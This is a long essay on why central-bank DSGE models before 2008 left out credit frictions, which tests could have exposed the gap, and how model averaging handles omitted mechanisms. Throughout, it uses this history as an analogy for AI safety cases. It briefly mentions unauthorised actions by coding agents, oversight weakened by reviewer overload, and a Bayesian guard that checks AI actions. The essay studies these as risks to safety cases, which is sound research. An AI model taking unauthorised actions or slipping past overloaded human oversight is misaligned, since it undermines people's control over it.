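According to *Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2014), most DSGE models that central banks used in 2007 were variants of one by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters. The standard version, from their *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), uses seven data series: output, consumption, investment, real wages, hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve controls. That rate is the only financial series. The model has no credit frictions (obstacles between lenders and borrowers), so a firm deep in debt can finance a new factory as cheaply as a firm with no debt.

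One term in the model could stand in for trouble in credit markets. *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2012) writes out the model in full, including a shock, b, that drives a wedge between the riskless interest rate and the return on capital. A jump in b makes households spend less and firms invest less, much as a credit crunch would. But b follows a random path, and nothing else in the model can raise it, not even a collapse in asset prices. It is a residual shock, a term that absorbs whatever the model's stated mechanisms do not explain.

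The model therefore could not express a vicious circle between asset prices and credit. Suppose the price of capital falls. Firms that borrowed to buy capital lose net worth (what they own minus what they owe), so lenders see them as riskier and charge them more. The firms then invest less, which lowers the price of capital again and reduces their net worth further. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published an influential model of this process, the financial accelerator, in 1999. In the linear form that Del Negro and Schorfheide use, its central equation is:

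spread = ζ × (q + k − n) + shocks

The spread is the expected return on capital minus the riskless interest rate, and it reflects the extra cost of borrowing. The variables q, k and n are the price of capital, the quantity of capital and borrowers' net worth, each expressed as an approximate percentage deviation from its steady state. So q + k − n shows how far leverage (the value of assets divided by net worth) is above normal, and ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the spread responds to leverage.

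Suppose a firm owns machines worth 200 and bought half of them with borrowed money. If the machines lose 10 percent of their value, they are worth 180 and the firm still owes 100, so its net worth falls from 100 to 80. Its leverage rises from 2 to 2.25, or about 12 percent. If ζ is 0.05, the quarterly spread rises by 0.6 percentage points, or 2.4 points at an annual rate. If weaker investment then lowers the price of machines by another 2 percent, net worth drops to about 76 and the total rise in the quarterly spread reaches 0.7 points.

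The Smets-Wouters model omits net worth, the effect of asset prices on net worth, and the effect of net worth on the spread. The extended model includes all three, with a second equation that tracks how net worth changes, and adds data on spreads. Del Negro and Schorfheide note that the extended equations reduce to the original ones when ζ and the new shocks are zero. In effect, the original model fixed ζ at zero, so data could change its other parameters but not that one, just as evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

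### A model with credit frictions already existed

By 2007 several economists had built DSGE models with a financial accelerator. In December 2003 Christiano, Motto and Rostagno published one that also had a banking sector, in *The Great Depression and the Friedman-Schwartz Hypothesis*. They fitted it to 13 data series from the 1920s and 1930s, including share prices, bank reserves and the premium on risky corporate bonds. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide call it the first large DSGE model with a credit friction that was suitable for forecasting and policy analysis.

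Central banks could easily have known about this work. Motto and Rostagno worked at the European Central Bank, which published their paper in its working paper series in March 2004. At the Bank of Canada, Christensen and Dib estimated another DSGE model with the accelerator in *The financial accelerator in an estimated New Keynesian model* (2008), which was online by June 2007. Bernanke himself had been chairman of the Federal Reserve since 2006.

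The 2003 model even dealt with a financial collapse. Christiano, Motto and Rostagno attributed the first phase of the Great Depression mainly to households moving money out of banks and into cash, which left businesses with less funding for investment. The accelerator then made things worse because the price of capital fell, deflation increased the real burden of existing debts, and the slump reduced what owners could earn from their capital. The economists concluded that a different monetary policy would have made the Depression milder.

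### The forecasts of January 2009

After the crisis, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide reconstructed what DSGE models would have forecast at several dates, using only the data available on each date. One date was 10 January 2009, nearly four months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The latest official output figures then covered the third quarter of 2008, so the forecasts had to include the fourth quarter, which had already ended. The economists compared the models' forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus, a survey of professional forecasters.

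| Version | Latest financial data | Forecast for the fourth quarter of 2008 | Forecast for 2009 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smets-Wouters | Third quarter | Missed the collapse | Rebound |
| With credit frictions | Third quarter, including spreads | Missed the steep fall | No rebound |
| With credit frictions and newer data | Fourth quarter, including spreads | About the same as Blue Chip | Very sluggish recovery |
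| What happened | | Steep fall | Very sluggish recovery |

The version with frictions needed newer data because Lehman failed late in the third quarter and had little effect on that quarter's average spread. The original model has no variable for spreads, so it could not have used the newer ones. It could have used the newer federal funds rate, but the comparison does not test it with that rate, so some of the improvement may have come from the interest rate alone. Liberty Street Economics' *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015) credits the improvement mainly to spreads, which seems likely.

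Credit frictions would not necessarily have warned central banks of the crisis. In reconstructed forecasts for July 2008, two months before Lehman failed, neither version with frictions predicted the collapse, although the actual figure fell just outside their 90 percent probability range. The original model did better in October 2007 than its reputation suggests. Its average forecast for growth in early 2008 was barely above zero, while Blue Chip forecasters expected at least 2 percent a year, and the economy did slow down.

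Del Negro and colleagues also benefited from hindsight. They used only data that forecasters could have known at the time, but they chose which friction to test after the crisis had shown that credit mattered. An economist in 2006 would have had many possible additions to the model to choose from.

### Why modellers left finance out

One explanation is that models with a financial sector were too hard to solve. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt say that before the crisis economists could not solve and estimate large nonlinear DSGE models, because the computing limits were "real and binding". This explains why central banks lacked models of sudden panics, in which small causes have large effects. It doesn't explain why their models left out the financial accelerator, which works in a linear model and which economists had already estimated.

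A better explanation is that, until 2008, post-war recessions in the United States and Western Europe did not seem closely tied to finance. The American savings and loan crisis stayed local, and the stock market falls of 1987 and 2001 did little damage to the wider economy. The Depression was very different. According to Christiano, Motto and Rostagno, US investment fell by 19 percentage points between 1929 and 1933, from 25 to 6 percent of output. In the nine post-war recessions they list, it never fell by more than about 5 points. A modeller who used only post-war data would have seen little need for a mechanism that makes investment collapse.

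Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt add that the available credit frictions seemed to have only small effects. Of the three studies they cite, only Kocherlakota's, from 2000, could have influenced central banks before the crisis. The other two date from 2013 and 2016, but they suggest that even economists who included the accelerator could easily have found that it made little difference.

Forecasting records also supported leaving finance out. In 2003 James Stock and Mark Watson found that asset prices were not particularly useful on average for forecasting output and inflation. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide later compared the two DSGE models over 1992 to 2011 and found that the version with financial frictions forecast better in times of financial distress but worse in tranquil times. A central bank that compared the models' forecasts over a quiet decade would have had a respectable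 reason to choose the one without finance.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a central bank's model, because missing a depression does far more harm than forecasting growth of 3.2 percent and getting 3.1. Stiglitz (2018), in *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong*, therefore wants economists to give deep downturns a high weight when they judge a model. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide conclude, more moderately, that macroeconomists had some reason before the crisis not to rely exclusively on the model with frictions, but no reason to ignore it. They suggest combining it with the model without frictions, using weights that change as conditions do.

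### How deep did the fault go?

Defenders of DSGE models consider the missing financial sector a fixable omission. Economists have since added banks and indebted borrowers while keeping the rest of the framework. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt accept that the models failed to signal the growing danger, but they point out that most academics, regulators and bankers had also not realised how large the shadow banking sector had become (shadow banks are lenders without the government protection that ordinary banks have). They also argue that writing a model in equations makes it easier for critics to spot what is missing.

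Stiglitz thinks the foundations of DSGE models are wrong and that adding more features won't fix them. He accepts that every model simplifies, but thinks these models oversimplify the things that matter most and add detail where simple assumptions would do. For example, they typically describe consumption through a single representative household that can borrow freely. In the crisis, banks could not get funds, which contradicts the core model. The spread equation answers only part of this objection, because it makes credit more expensive, while Stiglitz is worried about credit that people cannot get at all.

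He also objects to the linear approximations, which are valid only for small shocks and so exclude the large ones that matter most. A model of bank runs by Gertler and Kiyotaki (2015), which Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt describe, shows what a linear approximation can miss. Suppose shadow banks have assets of 120 and short-term debts of 100. If every lender demanded repayment at once, the banks would have to sell assets quickly at low prices, but they could still pay everyone, so no lender has a reason to run. If house prices then fall and the assets are worth 110, the banks are still solvent, but a quick sale would raise only 95. Each lender now has good reason to demand repayment if the others do, so a run becomes possible.

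If a hurried sale always costs 15, a run becomes possible when assets fall below 115. A fall from 120 to 116 is therefore safe from a run, but a fall to 114 is not. A straight-line approximation of the economy's behaviour at 120 cannot show this threshold. In safety-case terms, the run is a missing outcome, and the financial accelerator does not supply it. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide acknowledge a similar problem with their own linear models. A nonlinear model with credit frictions may forecast much like one without them in calm times, then behave very differently once borrowers hit their limits, so data from calm times would give an economist little help in telling the two apart.

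David Hendry and Grayham Mizon blame the mathematics of expectations, according to a summary of their work by the Oxford Martin School. People in a DSGE model plan by weighing possible futures by their probabilities, and the theory assumes that unanticipated changes do not affect these plans. But in a crisis the probabilities themselves shift, and people and governments abandon their plans. If that is right, adding a financial sector would not be enough to fix the models. Hendry and Mizon would put the useful parts of the theory inside a broader statistical framework that allows for past shifts and other influences the theory leaves out.

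The bank-run model assumes that people know what can happen in a crisis and how likely it is. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt find this implausible for an event that occurs two or three times a century, and they describe such models as still in their infancy.

The reconstructed forecasts support the defenders on the period after Lehman failed, when a known extension and fresh data were enough to match professional forecasters. They give the defenders much less support on the period before, because an omission can be very hard to find even if it is easy to repair once people know what it is. None of these comparisons shows that a repaired model would have predicted the crisis in 2006, and the repair that worked in January 2009 described indebted firms, while the crisis began with a run on lenders.

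### How far the comparison with AI safety cases goes

Some European Central Bank staff had published on credit frictions, just as some DeepMind researchers had written about risks that DeepMind's safety case left out. In both fields, good results under ordinary conditions can favour a framework that leaves out dangerous ones. An AI developer that tests a model only on routine tasks is in much the same position as an economist whose data cover fifty years of mild recessions.

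The biggest difference is that economists can check a macroeconomic model against new data every quarter, while a safety case typically makes one claim about a rare event. In the example with three listed pathways and one unlisted one, the safety case put the risk at 0.0003 when the true risk was 0.0103. One period without an accident is only 1.01 times as likely under the wrong figure as under the right one, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. The regulator would learn more from a hundred periods, but the chance of an accident in that time would be nearly two in three.

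Macroeconomists have a smaller advantage here than their two decades of forecasts suggest. Liberty Street Economics names only two turbulent periods between 1991 and 2011, the collapse of technology shares and the Great Recession. The many quiet quarters in between provided little evidence about how the economy behaves in a crisis.

AI developers can run the same AI model thousands of times and deliberately put it in unusual situations, which no central bank can do with an economy. These experiments can reveal a missing link only if somebody thinks to vary the right thing, but developers don't have to wait for a crisis to get data.

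Economists could also study the Great Depression, which had already shown that trouble in banks can bring down an economy. Christiano, Motto and Rostagno could test their model on it. No comparable AI disaster has occurred, so a developer cannot test its threat model in the same way.

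## Could tests have shown the omission before the crisis?

One test did show that something was wrong with the Smets-Wouters model, in a paper drafted in 2006 and published in 2007. It was much harder to show that the missing part was finance. Economists have since run several more tests on this model and its close relatives, often on data that end in 2004, so we can work out roughly what a careful central bank could have learned before the crisis.

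### A test from 2007 that found a fault but not its place

In *On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Schorfheide, Smets and Wouters (2006) tested a variant of the model on US data. They compared it with a vector autoregression (VAR), a purely statistical model that forecasts each series from the recent values of all seven. With four quarters of history, a VAR of this size has 196 coefficients on past values, each of which can be estimated freely. A DSGE model implies values for the same coefficients, but only in combinations that its theory allows.

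The test, called DSGE-VAR, blends the two models. In effect, the economists add artificial data generated by the DSGE model to the real data, then fit a VAR to the mixture. The ratio of artificial to real observations is λ (lambda). When λ is close to zero, the theory has almost no influence on the VAR, and when λ is infinite, the VAR must match the theory exactly. The economists score each λ by how probable the real data are under that blend, with a penalty for needless flexibility. If the DSGE model is right, the best λ should be very large.

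A case with one series shows how sensitive this is. Suppose a model implies that half of any deviation from normal carries over into the next quarter, and an economist has 120 quarters of data. If the share in the data is 0.55, the formula of Del Negro and colleagues gives an infinite λ, because the gap could easily be chance. At 0.6 the best λ drops to about 1.7, and at 0.7 to about 0.2. (These figures assume that the series varies as much in the data as in the model.)

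For the full model, the best λ was between 0.75 and 1.25, and this hardly changed across 58 thirty-year samples. In the main sample, from 1974 to early 2004, the odds in favour of the best blend over the pure DSGE model were about 10^30 to 1, which is overwhelming evidence that the pure model was misspecified.

A simpler comparison, between the DSGE model and a VAR with almost no theory in it, would have been misleading. In the main sample, the odds favored the DSGE model by 150 to 1, which looks like a pass, but in a sample that began and ended four years earlier, they were about a million to one against it.

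To locate the fault, Del Negro and colleagues compared how the economy responds to each shock in the pure model and in the best blend. The responses to monetary policy and technology shocks were similar, which reassured them. Some others differed substantially, especially in the long run, including the response to a shock to the price of installed capital. This suggested a fault related to investment but did not point to banks or borrowers in particular.

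The method can locate some faults. The economists deliberately removed habit formation, the feature that makes households slow to change their spending. In the stripped model, consumption jumped as soon as the interest rate changed, while in the blend it moved gradually. Anyone who saw this could guess that the model needed something to slow consumption down. A missing financial sector was unlikely to produce such a recognisable difference when the only financial series in the data was the central bank's interest rate.

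Central bankers had a good chance to hear about the test, because Del Negro and Schorfheide (2006) explained it for policy institutions in the Atlanta Fed's *Economic Review*. But the main paper described the misspecification as too large to ignore, though no longer large enough to keep such models out of daily policy work. In another paper, Del Negro and Schorfheide found that many of the model's policy prescriptions still held under several ways of allowing for misspecification. A central bank that followed this research closely could reasonably have kept using the model.

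An AI developer could run a similar test on a threat model that makes predictions about frequent events. Suppose a safety case for a coding agent implies that unauthorised actions happen only on long tasks with network access. The developer could fit a plain statistical model to everything in the logs, blend its predictions with the threat model's, and see how much weight the threat model should get. Catastrophes are too rare to test this way, so the test is useful only if the threat model for large harms also makes predictions about small ones.

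### What the investment shock was absorbing

A more direct approach is to study what the model fails to explain. Justiniano, Primiceri and Tambalotti (2009), in *Investment Shocks and the Relative Price of Investment*, did this with a close relative of the Smets-Wouters model and data from 1954 to the third quarter of 2008. In their model, firms turn investment goods (I) into working capital according to:

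new capital = μ × (1 − S) × I

Here S is the share of investment lost when firms change its pace, and μ (mu) is a random shock. If μ falls from 1 to 0.9, machines that would have added 100 units of capital add only 90. Nothing else in the model can change μ, so it is a residual shock.

The economists separated μ from technical progress that makes machines cheaper, which they could measure from the price of investment goods. This progress accounted for almost none of the business cycle. The residual μ, which the model did not explain, accounted for 48 percent of the variance of output, 64 percent for hours worked and 71 percent for investment (a table in the same paper has slightly different figures).

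Justiniano and colleagues then asked what μ might be. In a 1997 model by Carlstrom and Fuerst, lenders use resources to check on failing borrowers, which destroys part of the investment. New capital equals (1 − θ) × I, where θ (theta) is the share destroyed. Since 1 − θ takes the place of μ in the equation, an economist whose model has no lenders would record financial trouble as a fall in μ.

They checked this against the gap in yield between the riskiest and the safest investment-grade corporate bonds, a series the model did not use. When the gap widened, μ tended to fall. They call this negative correlation strong but give no figure for it. They found similar correlations using the gap between risky corporate bonds and government bonds. The gap's spike at the end of 2008 coincided with a large fall in μ.

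They also report that μ alone reproduces the depth of the 2008 recession almost exactly. But estimation sets μ to whatever makes the model match the data, so μ would probably account for any investment-led recession, regardless of its cause. The bond spread is much better evidence because it was not used in the estimation.

Asset prices were another clue. In the estimated model, the price of capital rises in recessions, presumably because a fall in μ makes installed capital scarce, whereas asset prices collapse in a financial crisis. Justiniano and colleagues list this mismatch as a shortcoming of their model. It suggests that a random shock to μ is a poor substitute for modeling the financial sector, even if it fits investment well.

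In 2007, economists could have compared the investment shock μ with bond spreads, because the spread data go back decades and the Smets-Wouters model has a shock of the same general kind. It is less clear how convincing the result would have been, since the published correlation includes data from 2008.

Incident reports at an AI company have residuals too, usually under names like "operator error" or "misconfiguration". Suppose 60 of 100 incidents are labelled this way, and the safety case treats their rate as constant. The developer could compare the monthly count with figures the safety team doesn't normally use, such as the number of AI-written changes each human reviewer has to check. If the two rise together, some of the incidents labelled "operator error" probably result from a decline in oversight that the threat model leaves out.

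### Adding a free term to each part of the model

Inoue, Kuo and Rossi (2015), in *Identifying the Sources of Model Misspecification*, tried to locate faults by adding terms that would be zero if the model were right. They illustrate the idea with a household that has savings a and income y. It earns a fixed interest rate r, expects its present income to last, and spends:

c = r/(1+r) × a + y

The household's savings in the next period are (1+r) × (a + y − c). With an interest rate r of 5 percent, savings a of 210 and income y of 40, the household's spending c is 10 + 40 = 50. The remaining 200 grows back to 210.

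Inoue and colleagues add three terms: u changes how much the household values spending, v changes the return on savings, and w adds money to the budget or removes it. They then work out which terms would move away from zero under each of three mistakes. The numbers below continue the example.

| What the model gets wrong | Example | Term that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Some income is temporary | A one-off bonus of 21 raises spending by 1, but the model predicts 21 | u |
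| Returns vary | The 200 left over shrinks to 180 instead of growing to 210 | v |
| The savings data contain errors | Records show 231 when the household has 210, so both equations are slightly off | w, and perhaps u |

In the first row, spending is 20 lower than the model predicts, but the budget still adds up, so v and w stay near zero and u accounts for the difference. The term shows where the model goes wrong, but its name suggests the wrong cause, because the household's tastes have not changed. Inoue and colleagues therefore warn against treating these terms as real shocks. They want economists to repair the part of the model that a term points to, then test again.

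When the method was applied to a standard model with seven shocks and six added terms, using US data from 1954 to 2004, three of the added terms mattered. The term for household labour accounted for 58 percent of the error in forecasting wage growth a quarter ahead, and the term for intermediate goods accounted for 15 percent of the error in forecasting inflation. The term for the bond market accounted for 44 percent of the error in forecasting interest rates five years ahead.

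The bond-market term was especially large in the early 1980s, which Inoue and colleagues suggest may be due to a change in monetary policy, so the term may not represent the missing financial sector, as it first appears to. Their test also took the model's usual shocks as given and added terms on top of them. The investment shock, the most suspicious part of the model, could therefore still absorb errors in how the model treated investment. That shock still explained more than half of the error in forecasting output growth a quarter ahead, which is probably why the added term for capital stayed close to zero.

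Den Haan and Drechsel (2020), in *Agnostic Structural Disturbances (ASDs)*, tested the standard shocks by letting a new shock enter every equation with a free coefficient, then checking whether it did better than one of the standard shocks after a penalty for the extra coefficients. On the US data that Smets and Wouters had used, the investment shock and the risk-premium shock failed, out of seven standard shocks. The risk-premium shock is the residual b that could stand in for a credit crunch.

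To see how reliable the test was, they generated 1,000 artificial datasets in each of two experiments and estimated a model with one wrong shock. The fault was small, since the omitted shock caused at most 10 percent of the variation in any series. The test rejected the faulty model every time. When the model was correct, the test wrongly rejected it about 12 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

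The same experiments show that a small fault in a model can greatly distort its estimates. In one of them, the average estimate of capital's share of production was 0.09 when the true value was 0.19. A standard comparison of fit often ranked the faulty model above the true one, doing so in 17 percent of the datasets in one experiment and 47 percent in the other. These results may somewhat overstate the new test's performance, because the artificial economy matched the model in every respect except the shocks.

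Den Haan and Drechsel came close to finding the omission but did not identify it as finance. They interpreted the best replacement for the investment shock as "investment modernisation", since it raises investment while making old equipment wear out faster. Justiniano and colleagues had looked at much the same part of the model and interpreted it as trouble in credit markets. The bond spread supported their explanation, whereas Den Haan and Drechsel relied on the estimated coefficients and responses.

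The equivalent for a safety case is to add an "other cause" branch to every step of the argument and record which of these branches accumulate near misses. AECL did something like this for the Therac-25 when it included all software faults as a single event. The experience of Inoue and colleagues suggests that reviewers should also be free to file an incident under "other cause" even when an existing category could fit it, because a broad category like "misuse" can otherwise hide a missing one indefinitely.

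### Feeding the model false data

The tests so far measure how well a model fits real data. Another test, which can be just as informative, is to give a model data for which its conclusion is false and see whether the conclusion changes.

*Testing for Spurious Dynamics in Structural Models with Applications to Monetary Policy* (Dmitriev and Atolia, 2021) tests the conclusion that monetary policy has a strong effect on the economy. The economists generated 300 artificial versions of Smets and Wouters' series. In these, output, inflation and the other four non-financial series varied much as they do in reality, but the interest rate had no influence on them. The interest rate could still respond to output and inflation, as a central bank's would.

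Estimated on these data, the Smets-Wouters model still showed output falling by 0.35 percent after an interest-rate rise of 0.27 percentage points, even though the true effect was zero. This was larger than the effect estimated on the real data, where a rise of 0.24 points lowered output by 0.2 percent. Also cutting the link from the economy back to the interest rate did not change the result.

Dmitriev and Atolia trace the problem to the structure of the model. Monetary policy can be weak in this model only if firms change their prices freely. Inflation is fairly stable in the data, so the estimates imply that prices are sticky and that policy is therefore strong. In reality, policy can also fail for other reasons, such as when lower central bank rates don't lead to cheaper mortgages. A model without lenders cannot represent that failure, so no data could lead its users to conclude that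 it had occurred.

This shows that the model's estimate adds little to the evidence that prices are sticky. There may be good evidence for that from elsewhere, and the result doesn't show that monetary policy is weak. A simple VAR with three variables did better, since its estimated effect on false data averaged zero. But the VAR's real-data estimate for unemployment was within the range that false data produced, and only its estimate for inflation was clearly outside that range.

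DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro fails a version of this test that can be done on paper. Its sixteen test results, and therefore its conclusion, would be the same even if severe harm did not require stealth. A more demanding version applies the safety case's argument to an AI model that researchers know to be unsafe.

McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, gave the Smets-Wouters model data that made no economic sense. They swapped its seven data series, so that the model might receive hours worked as inflation and investment as hours worked. They estimated the model on the correct order and on all 5,039 wrong ones. The data ran from 1956 to 2018. They used the first 200 quarters to estimate the model and the last 51 to check its forecasts.

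| Measure | Wrong orders that beat the right one |
|---|---|
| Fit to the estimation data, allowing for prior beliefs about the parameters | 0 percent |
| Probability the model gave to the later data | 8 percent |
| Forecast error, as an average improvement across the series | 38 percent |
| Forecast error, scaled by how much each series varies | 51 percent |

On the last measure, the right order scored 1.39 and the best wrong order scored 0.53. Always predicting the average would score about 1.

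The first row favours the model. The right order fitted the estimation data better than any wrong one, so the theory captures something about the real economy, although the prior beliefs may have helped. The forecasts are much worse, but they cover roughly spring 2006 to the end of 2018, which includes the crisis. According to McDonald and Shalizi, the model lagged the 2009 recession, underestimated it, and then kept predicting a recovery that never came. A scrambled model could beat it partly by luck. The result would be more worrying if it also held for forecasts of a calm decade.

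They also tested whether the model's parameters could be estimated accurately if the model were true. They generated data from the model and estimated its parameters from that data, repeating this 100 times. Forecasts stopped improving after about 100 years of data, and some parameter estimates were still badly wrong after 275 years. Estimates of the parameter that describes how labour supply responds to wages were about 93 percent too low. With only 50 years of real data, an economist could easily have mistaken an omission for an unusual parameter value.

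A developer could shuffle a safety case in a similar way. One group of reviewers would get the real document, and another would get a version with the test results attached to the wrong claims, such as cybersecurity scores under a claim about biology. If both groups found the argument equally convincing, the evidence had little effect on their judgment.

### What a central bank could have known in 2007

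Most of these tests appeared after the crisis, but few of them needed data from after it.

| Test | Data | Date of publication or draft | Possible with data available in 2007? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE-VAR (Del Negro and colleagues) | 1954–2004 | Draft 2006, journal 2007 | Yes |
| Investment shock against bond spreads (Justiniano and colleagues) | 1954–2008 | 2009 | Yes, without the evidence from 2008 |
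| Added terms (Inoue and colleagues) | 1954–2004 | 2015 | Yes |
| Free shocks in every equation (Den Haan and Drechsel) | Smets and Wouters' US data | 2020 | Yes |
| Data without policy effects (Dmitriev and Atolia) | Based on Smets and Wouters' US data | 2021 | Yes |
| Swapped series (McDonald and Shalizi) | 1956–2018 | 2022 | Yes, with an earlier period for the forecasts |

Central banks mostly lacked the idea for each test and a reason to run it. Computing power was a smaller obstacle. Trying all 5,039 wrong orders took more than a billion evaluations of the model's fit, but a few dozen random orders are enough to reveal a success rate of 38 or 51 percent.

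If a central bank had nevertheless run all six tests, it would have known that its model was misspecified, that a shock it could not explain drove nearly half of the variation in output, and that the worst faults were probably near investment and interest rates. It would still have had to choose between explanations, because different economists attributed faults in this area to credit markets, the modernisation of equipment and a change in monetary policy.

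The best guide, the bond spread, came from outside the model. Finding such a series takes some luck. If an economist compares a residual with 100 unrelated series, using a test that wrongly finds a match 5 percent of the time, about five will appear to match. Economic series drift slowly, which makes false matches even more common. Justiniano and colleagues had a better reason to look at spreads, because Carlstrom and Fuerst's model explained why credit trouble would show up in that particular shock. An AI developer would similarly do better to start from a few plausible mechanisms, such as overloaded reviewers, than to search every available metric.

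A test of residuals also works only if the missing mechanism has already affected the data. Credit conditions had varied since the 1950s, so the omitted link between credit and investment had affected the data even in mild recessions. But the post-war data contained no run on shadow banks on the scale of 2008, so the residuals would have given little indication that one was possible.

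## Does averaging over several models cover what each leaves out?

A central bank that distrusted its model in 2007 could have averaged the forecasts of several models instead of picking a single replacement. If one model leaves out credit and another leaves out trade, the average seems to cover both. Safety cases rely on the same idea when they offer several arguments for one claim, or when several reviewers check it.

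### What the weights mean

The standard method is Bayesian model averaging. The forecast for any event is a weighted sum:

P(event | data) = w₁ × P₁(event) + w₂ × P₂(event) + …

Each model's weight comes from Bayes' rule:

wₖ = P(data | model k) × P(model k) / (the same product, summed over all the models)

P(model k) is the probability the analyst gives model k before seeing the data. P(data | model k) is the probability of the data under model k, averaged over the model's plausible parameter values. The weight is therefore the probability that model k is true, assuming that one of the listed models is.

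*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) explains what happens when the true model may not be on the list of models being averaged. It uses a distinction from the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. In an "M-closed" problem, the true model is on the list, but the analyst doesn't know which one it is. In an "M-open" problem, the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down. A safety case with a structural omission is M-open, even if its authors don't realise it. However, *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that the usual software for Bayesian model averaging treats the problem as M-closed by default.

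In an M-open problem, the weights still add up to one, and as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model closest to the truth in relative entropy. Relative entropy is the average gap between the log probabilities that the truth and the model assign to the data.

Suppose a fault appears in half of all test runs. Model A puts its probability at 40 percent and model B at 70 percent. A is closer to the truth, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.020 against 0.087 for B. If the two models start with equal weight, then after 100 runs with 50 faults Bayes' rule favours A by about 800 to 1, and the averaged forecast is about 40 percent. More data would make the analyst more certain of this wrong answer.

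### Choosing weights by forecasting record

Weighting A by two thirds and B by one third would have given a better forecast, exactly 50 percent. To find such weights by stacking, the analyst leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the missing observation. She then picks the weights whose combined forecast would have scored best. A prediction pool does much the same with a series of forecasts over time, and neither method assumes that any of the models is true.

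Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems, partly because Bayesian weights can depend on details that hardly affect the forecasts. If an analyst makes a parameter's plausible range ten times wider, the model's predictions may barely change, but its weight can fall by a factor of 10. They would prefer to replace the list of models with one larger model that includes the others as special cases. The DSGE model with credit frictions includes the Smets-Wouters model in this way, but somebody had to work out the equations first.

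### What no set of weights can do

If the fault really appeared in 90 percent of runs, no weighting of A and B would produce that figure, because an average of 40 and 70 percent can't exceed 70 percent. The same limit applies to rare disasters. Suppose ten models each give a disaster a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. Any weighted average of those probabilities is also 1 in 10,000 or less. If the true probability is 1 in 100, the average understates it by a factor of at least 100. If all ten models give the disaster zero probability, the average is also zero.

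Averaging helps if at least one model includes the disaster. If a model with a tenth of the weight gives the disaster a probability of 1 in 20, the average is at least 1 in 200. The average covers only what at least one model includes, so ten models from the same school of thought may cover little more than one does.

Even then, a calm period can remove most of a crisis model's weight. Suppose a calm-weather model beats the crisis model by 0.1 log points a quarter, giving each quarter's outcome about 10 percent more probability. After 40 quarters the calm model leads by 4 log points, so odds that started even are about 55 to 1 in its favour. Its lead doesn't depend on how badly it would predict a crisis, because the data contain no crisis. If the crisis model puts the chance of a crash next quarter at 1 in 20 and the calm model puts it at 1 in 10,000, equal weights give a risk of about 1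 in 40, but Bayesian weights give about 1 in 1,000.

A crash is 500 times as probable under the crisis model as under the calm model, so if one comes, the odds shift to about 9 to 1 in the crisis model's favour. The correction is fast, but it comes after the crash. If there had been 80 calm quarters first, the calm model would have led by about 3,000 to 1 before the crash and by 6 to 1 after it. Stacking is less extreme, but it also scores models on past data.

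### Pooling two models of the American economy

Del Negro and colleagues tested how such weights behave, using two versions of a modified Smets-Wouters model, one with credit frictions and one without. At each of 78 quarterly dates from early 1992 to mid-2011, both versions forecast average output growth and inflation over a year, using only data available at the time. The economists imagined a policymaker who receives these forecasts from two teams and must combine them.

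The study compared four ways of setting the two models' weights. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the models is true. A static pool uses the single fixed mixture with the best past record. A dynamic pool lets the best mixture drift over time, so older results gradually count for less. The fourth method always gives each model half the weight.

| Method | Weight on the model with credit frictions | Log points behind the dynamic pool |
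|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | Near 0 for almost four years, then near 1 from the end of 2002 | 4.1 to 5.0 |
| Static pool | Swings between extremes for ten years, then follows the dynamic pool slowly | 5.0 to 5.9 |
| Equal weights | Always 0.5 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Dynamic pool | 0.5 in 1992, lower in the late 1990s, about 0.7 in 2003, 0.4 in 2006, 0.5 at the end of 2008, 0.8 in 2010 | – |

(The ranges cover three versions of the dynamic pool.)

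Equal weights, which ignore the data, beat both Bayesian averaging and the static pool. The quiet 1990s had favoured the model without finance, and both methods were slow to shift weight away from it when technology shares collapsed around 2000. The dynamic pool also adjusted late, but sooner than they did. It has a small but real advantage. Its lead of 5 log points over 78 forecasts means it gave the actual outcome about 7 percent more probability on average, and because the forecasts overlap, they are not 78 separate tests.

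Bayesian averaging did well just before the crisis, putting nearly all its weight on the model with finance, but only when it included the current quarter's interest rates and spreads, which are available before the output figures. When Del Negro and colleagues repeated the exercise without them, the finance model's weight before the crisis was close to zero, although the two models' scores had not changed much. A policymaker using Bayesian averaging could therefore have gone into 2008 almost certain of either model.

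Pooling also shows a policymaker where the models disagree, which a single averaged number would hide. By the end of 2008 the dynamic pool gave each model about half the weight, and its forecast for growth had two peaks, one for each model. The economists then asked what would happen if the Federal Reserve responded directly to the labour market. Both models predicted higher output. The finance model predicted about one percentage point more inflation, while the other model's forecast was much less certain, with inflation possibly falling.

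The pool did well in the January 2009 forecasts because one of its two models already included credit frictions. If both had been variants of Smets-Wouters without those frictions, no weighting would have linked borrowers' net worth to the cost of credit. Neither model included runs on shadow banks, so the pool could not represent them either.

### A Bayesian guard against harmful actions

Some AI researchers want to build averaging over theories, or something more cautious, into AI systems themselves. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that checks each action before an AI takes it. The paper compares the guard to a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world that fits the available data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the majority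 can outweigh a correct warning. If it adopts the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the danger, but it may forbid almost everything.

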